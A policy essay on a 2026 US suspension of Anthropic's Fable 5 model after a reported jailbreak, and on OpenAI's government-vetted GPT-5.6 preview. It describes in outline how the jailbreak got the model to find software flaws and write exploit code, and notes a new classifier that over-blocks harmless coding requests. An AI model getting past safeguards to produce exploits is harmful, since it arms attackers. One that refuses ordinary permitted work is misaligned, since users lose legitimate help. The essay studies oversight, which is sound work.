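The letter warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. It was prompted by Amazon researchers' discovery of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously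 to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. By the end of June it had tested this claim more widely. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, at least eight in all, could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

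On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to organisations on an approved list attached to his letter, which Axios saw. Fable 5 remained suspended. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the models, but looks odd if the danger was a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

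Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's commitments. The company agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

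### A launch for approved customers

While Fable 5 was off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next models, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June a small group of partners got access. The company proposed names and officials gave feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

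In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the company's most dangerous category for hacking. Sol found flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser, along with some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI still defended a phased release, because such tests can't cover every way people might use a model. But it did not want government control of access to become the long-term default.

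Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Altman had sales to lose, but it is useful to separate testing a model from choosing its customers, as he did. A preview meant to find weaknesses needs customers who will push the model hard, while one meant to keep it from foreign spies needs customers the government trusts. Officials published no criteria, so outsiders can't tell which purpose the customer list served or whether it suited either. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan also feared that officials could favour some companies and that the others would have no way to appeal.

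The preview ended on 9 July, after 13 days and more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios' *Scoop* (8 July 2026), a source said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licences for releasing AI models. Ten days after that order, however, the Commerce Department required an export licence for Anthropic's models.

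It matters who decided, because a company that freely chose to wait is responsible for what its customers lost. OpenAI probably did not feel entirely free. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

### What outsiders can check

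| Evidence | What the public has |
|---|---|
| Lutnick's letters to Anthropic | Passages reported by journalists who saw copies |
| Amazon's report on the jailbreak | Anthropic's description of it |
| The government's assessment of the risk | Kessler's statement that it made one |
| Comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models | Anthropic's results |
| Changes to Fable 5 | Anthropic's description and one success rate |
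| Changes to GPT-5.6 | Altman's statement that there were many |

Most of the evidence about the danger comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. If its comparison is right, the jailbreak Amazon demonstrated added almost no risk. But the demonstration covered only what the researchers tried, and the same method might have achieved more. Officials also had some reason to doubt Fable 5's safeguards in general. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for the model within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. None of this evidence shows whether a foreign intelligence service was using the models.

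The main change to Fable 5 was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also writes that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, that is awkward for the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI and acted when the old safeguards were in place.

Anthropic could have trained the classifier while people kept using Fable 5. If it would have done so without the order, the suspension protected the public from this jailbreak for 18 days at most. If Anthropic really was ignoring the problem, the order may have protected the public for longer by forcing the company to fix it.

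Even less information is available about GPT-5.6. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). In an interview quoted in Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, he said officials would report a problem, and OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was good. Without a list of the changes, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a serious danger during the 13 days or adjusted a few filters.

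Nobody has measured what users lost either. Fable 5 had been public for only three days and people could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, so most lost only the difference between the two models for less than three weeks. Security teams probably lost more. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse its decision, but there is no count of the flaws they would have found.

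Anthropic's finances don't show how much the suspension cost. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus lists the suspension among the government actions that could hurt its business. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but the suspension fell entirely in the second, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives several other reasons for the slowdown, including stronger competition and unpopular models. One drawback continued after the suspension ended, because the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure.

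The order of 12 June may have been reasonable as an emergency measure, because officials had a report from a source they considered highly credible and could reverse a suspension within days. The following two weeks are harder to defend on the public evidence. The department had its own testing centre, and trying Amazon's prompts on other models should have taken a few days at most. Kessler said the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risk. If that evaluation showed that Fable 5 gave attackers something other models did not, publishing the finding would have answered much of the criticism.

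### Stating the danger so that someone can test it

A later evaluator could judge a decision much better if decision-makers recorded a few things at the time, starting with the danger they feared. "The model might help foreign spies" is too vague to test. A testable claim would specify the user, the task and the comparison. For example, officials could have claimed that a competent programmer using this jailbreak could build working exploits with Fable 5 that the same programmer could not build with any other public model.

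In July Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily attackers can learn the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before any other tool could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A dated score therefore preserves the baseline people had when they made the decision.

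Anthropic drafted this scale just after arguing that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and a jailbreak that gives them nothing new scores zero on it. This is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to do the scoring. CNAS had already proposed similar criteria on 26 June, and it wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models.

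In November 2026, OpenAI adopted a broader approach, described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A safety case gives later evaluators specific claims to check. A decision to withhold a model needs a similar document, arguing that the danger is real and estimating what would be lost by delaying.

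### Forecasts and conditions for ending

People made dated forecasts in June about the ban, but not about the danger. The betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance that Fable 5 would return before 1 July at 68% and 71%, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, so whether the model returned before 1 July depends on which event counts as its return. A forecast is only useful later if it defines such terms in advance.

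Decision-makers should give two probabilities for the harm they fear, one with the restraint and one without. The difference between them is p × r in the earlier formula, the chance that the restraint prevents the harm. Usually only one can be checked, but a short suspension is a partial exception because the technology comes back. If an official had written on 12 June that public access to Fable 5 carried a 5% chance of a specified attack within three months, reviewers could have tested that estimate against events from July to September, with some allowance for the new classifier.

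One such test would prove little. But if officials forecast a 5% chance of harm in each of 40 independent cases, harm should occur in about two. If it occurred in six or more, the officials were probably underestimating the danger, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if their forecasts were accurate.

A restraint also needs a condition for ending it. Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026) reports that, on the day of the order, an official said it would last until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps a few weeks. The reported terms of 30 June concern Anthropic's commitments instead. An evaluator can't tell whether officials had finished protecting their systems by then or had dropped that condition.

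A better condition would have required the new classifier to block Amazon's technique in at least 99% of attempts when CAISI tested it. A time limit also helps. The executive order of 2 June lets developers volunteer a model for government testing for up to 30 days before release, and a suspension could also expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with reasons. In 2019 OpenAI promised to revisit its GPT-2 strategy after six months, but it did not set a test for the model to pass.

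### Logs and outside assessors

Someone should begin recording losses and incidents on the day of the decision, because some of the evidence may not last. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If it deleted the data after that, the best evidence of what people did with the model from 9 to 12 June was gone by mid-July. Anthropic could keep totals for longer, such as the number of attempted attacks and of harmless requests blocked, without keeping anyone's conversations.

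Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and CNAS wants a central place to report jailbreaks. Neither plan includes a record of the benefits lost because of a restriction. Officials who relied on these plans would have plenty of evidence of danger and almost none of lost benefits, which would make the next restriction look better than it is.

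An outside assessor should be independent of whoever made the decision. CAISI can assess Anthropic's decisions to withhold a model. It can't independently assess the June order, because it belongs to the department that issued the order, and Kessler named it as the body responsible for assessing the risk. An auditor working for Congress would be a better choice. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could assess company decisions, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to have them.

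### When the grounds are dangerous to publish

Publishing the reasons for a restraint can spread the danger. If Commerce had published Amazon's exact prompts on 12 June, attackers could have tried them on other companies' models. This is a good reason to withhold the prompts for a time, but not everything else. Anthropic had already revealed that evening that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix any flaws.

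Officials can prove later what their reasons were without revealing them at the time. They could run the full report through a hash function, a procedure that turns a file into a short string of characters, and publish only the string. Nobody can feasibly work out the report from the string, but changing one word of the report would produce a different string. When officials released the report, anyone could confirm that nobody had rewritten it to fit later events. The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 had a simpler version of this idea, which was to publish the papers later with their original dates.

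Developers normally get 90 days to fix a software flaw before it is made public, and the same delay might suit a jailbreak. Evidence from spies may have to stay secret for decades. In that case, an assessor with a security clearance could read the sealed file and publish only a conclusion, such as whether the jailbreak let Fable 5 do anything that Haiku 4.5 could not. The public would then have to trust the assessor instead of choosing between Anthropic's account and Lutnick's.
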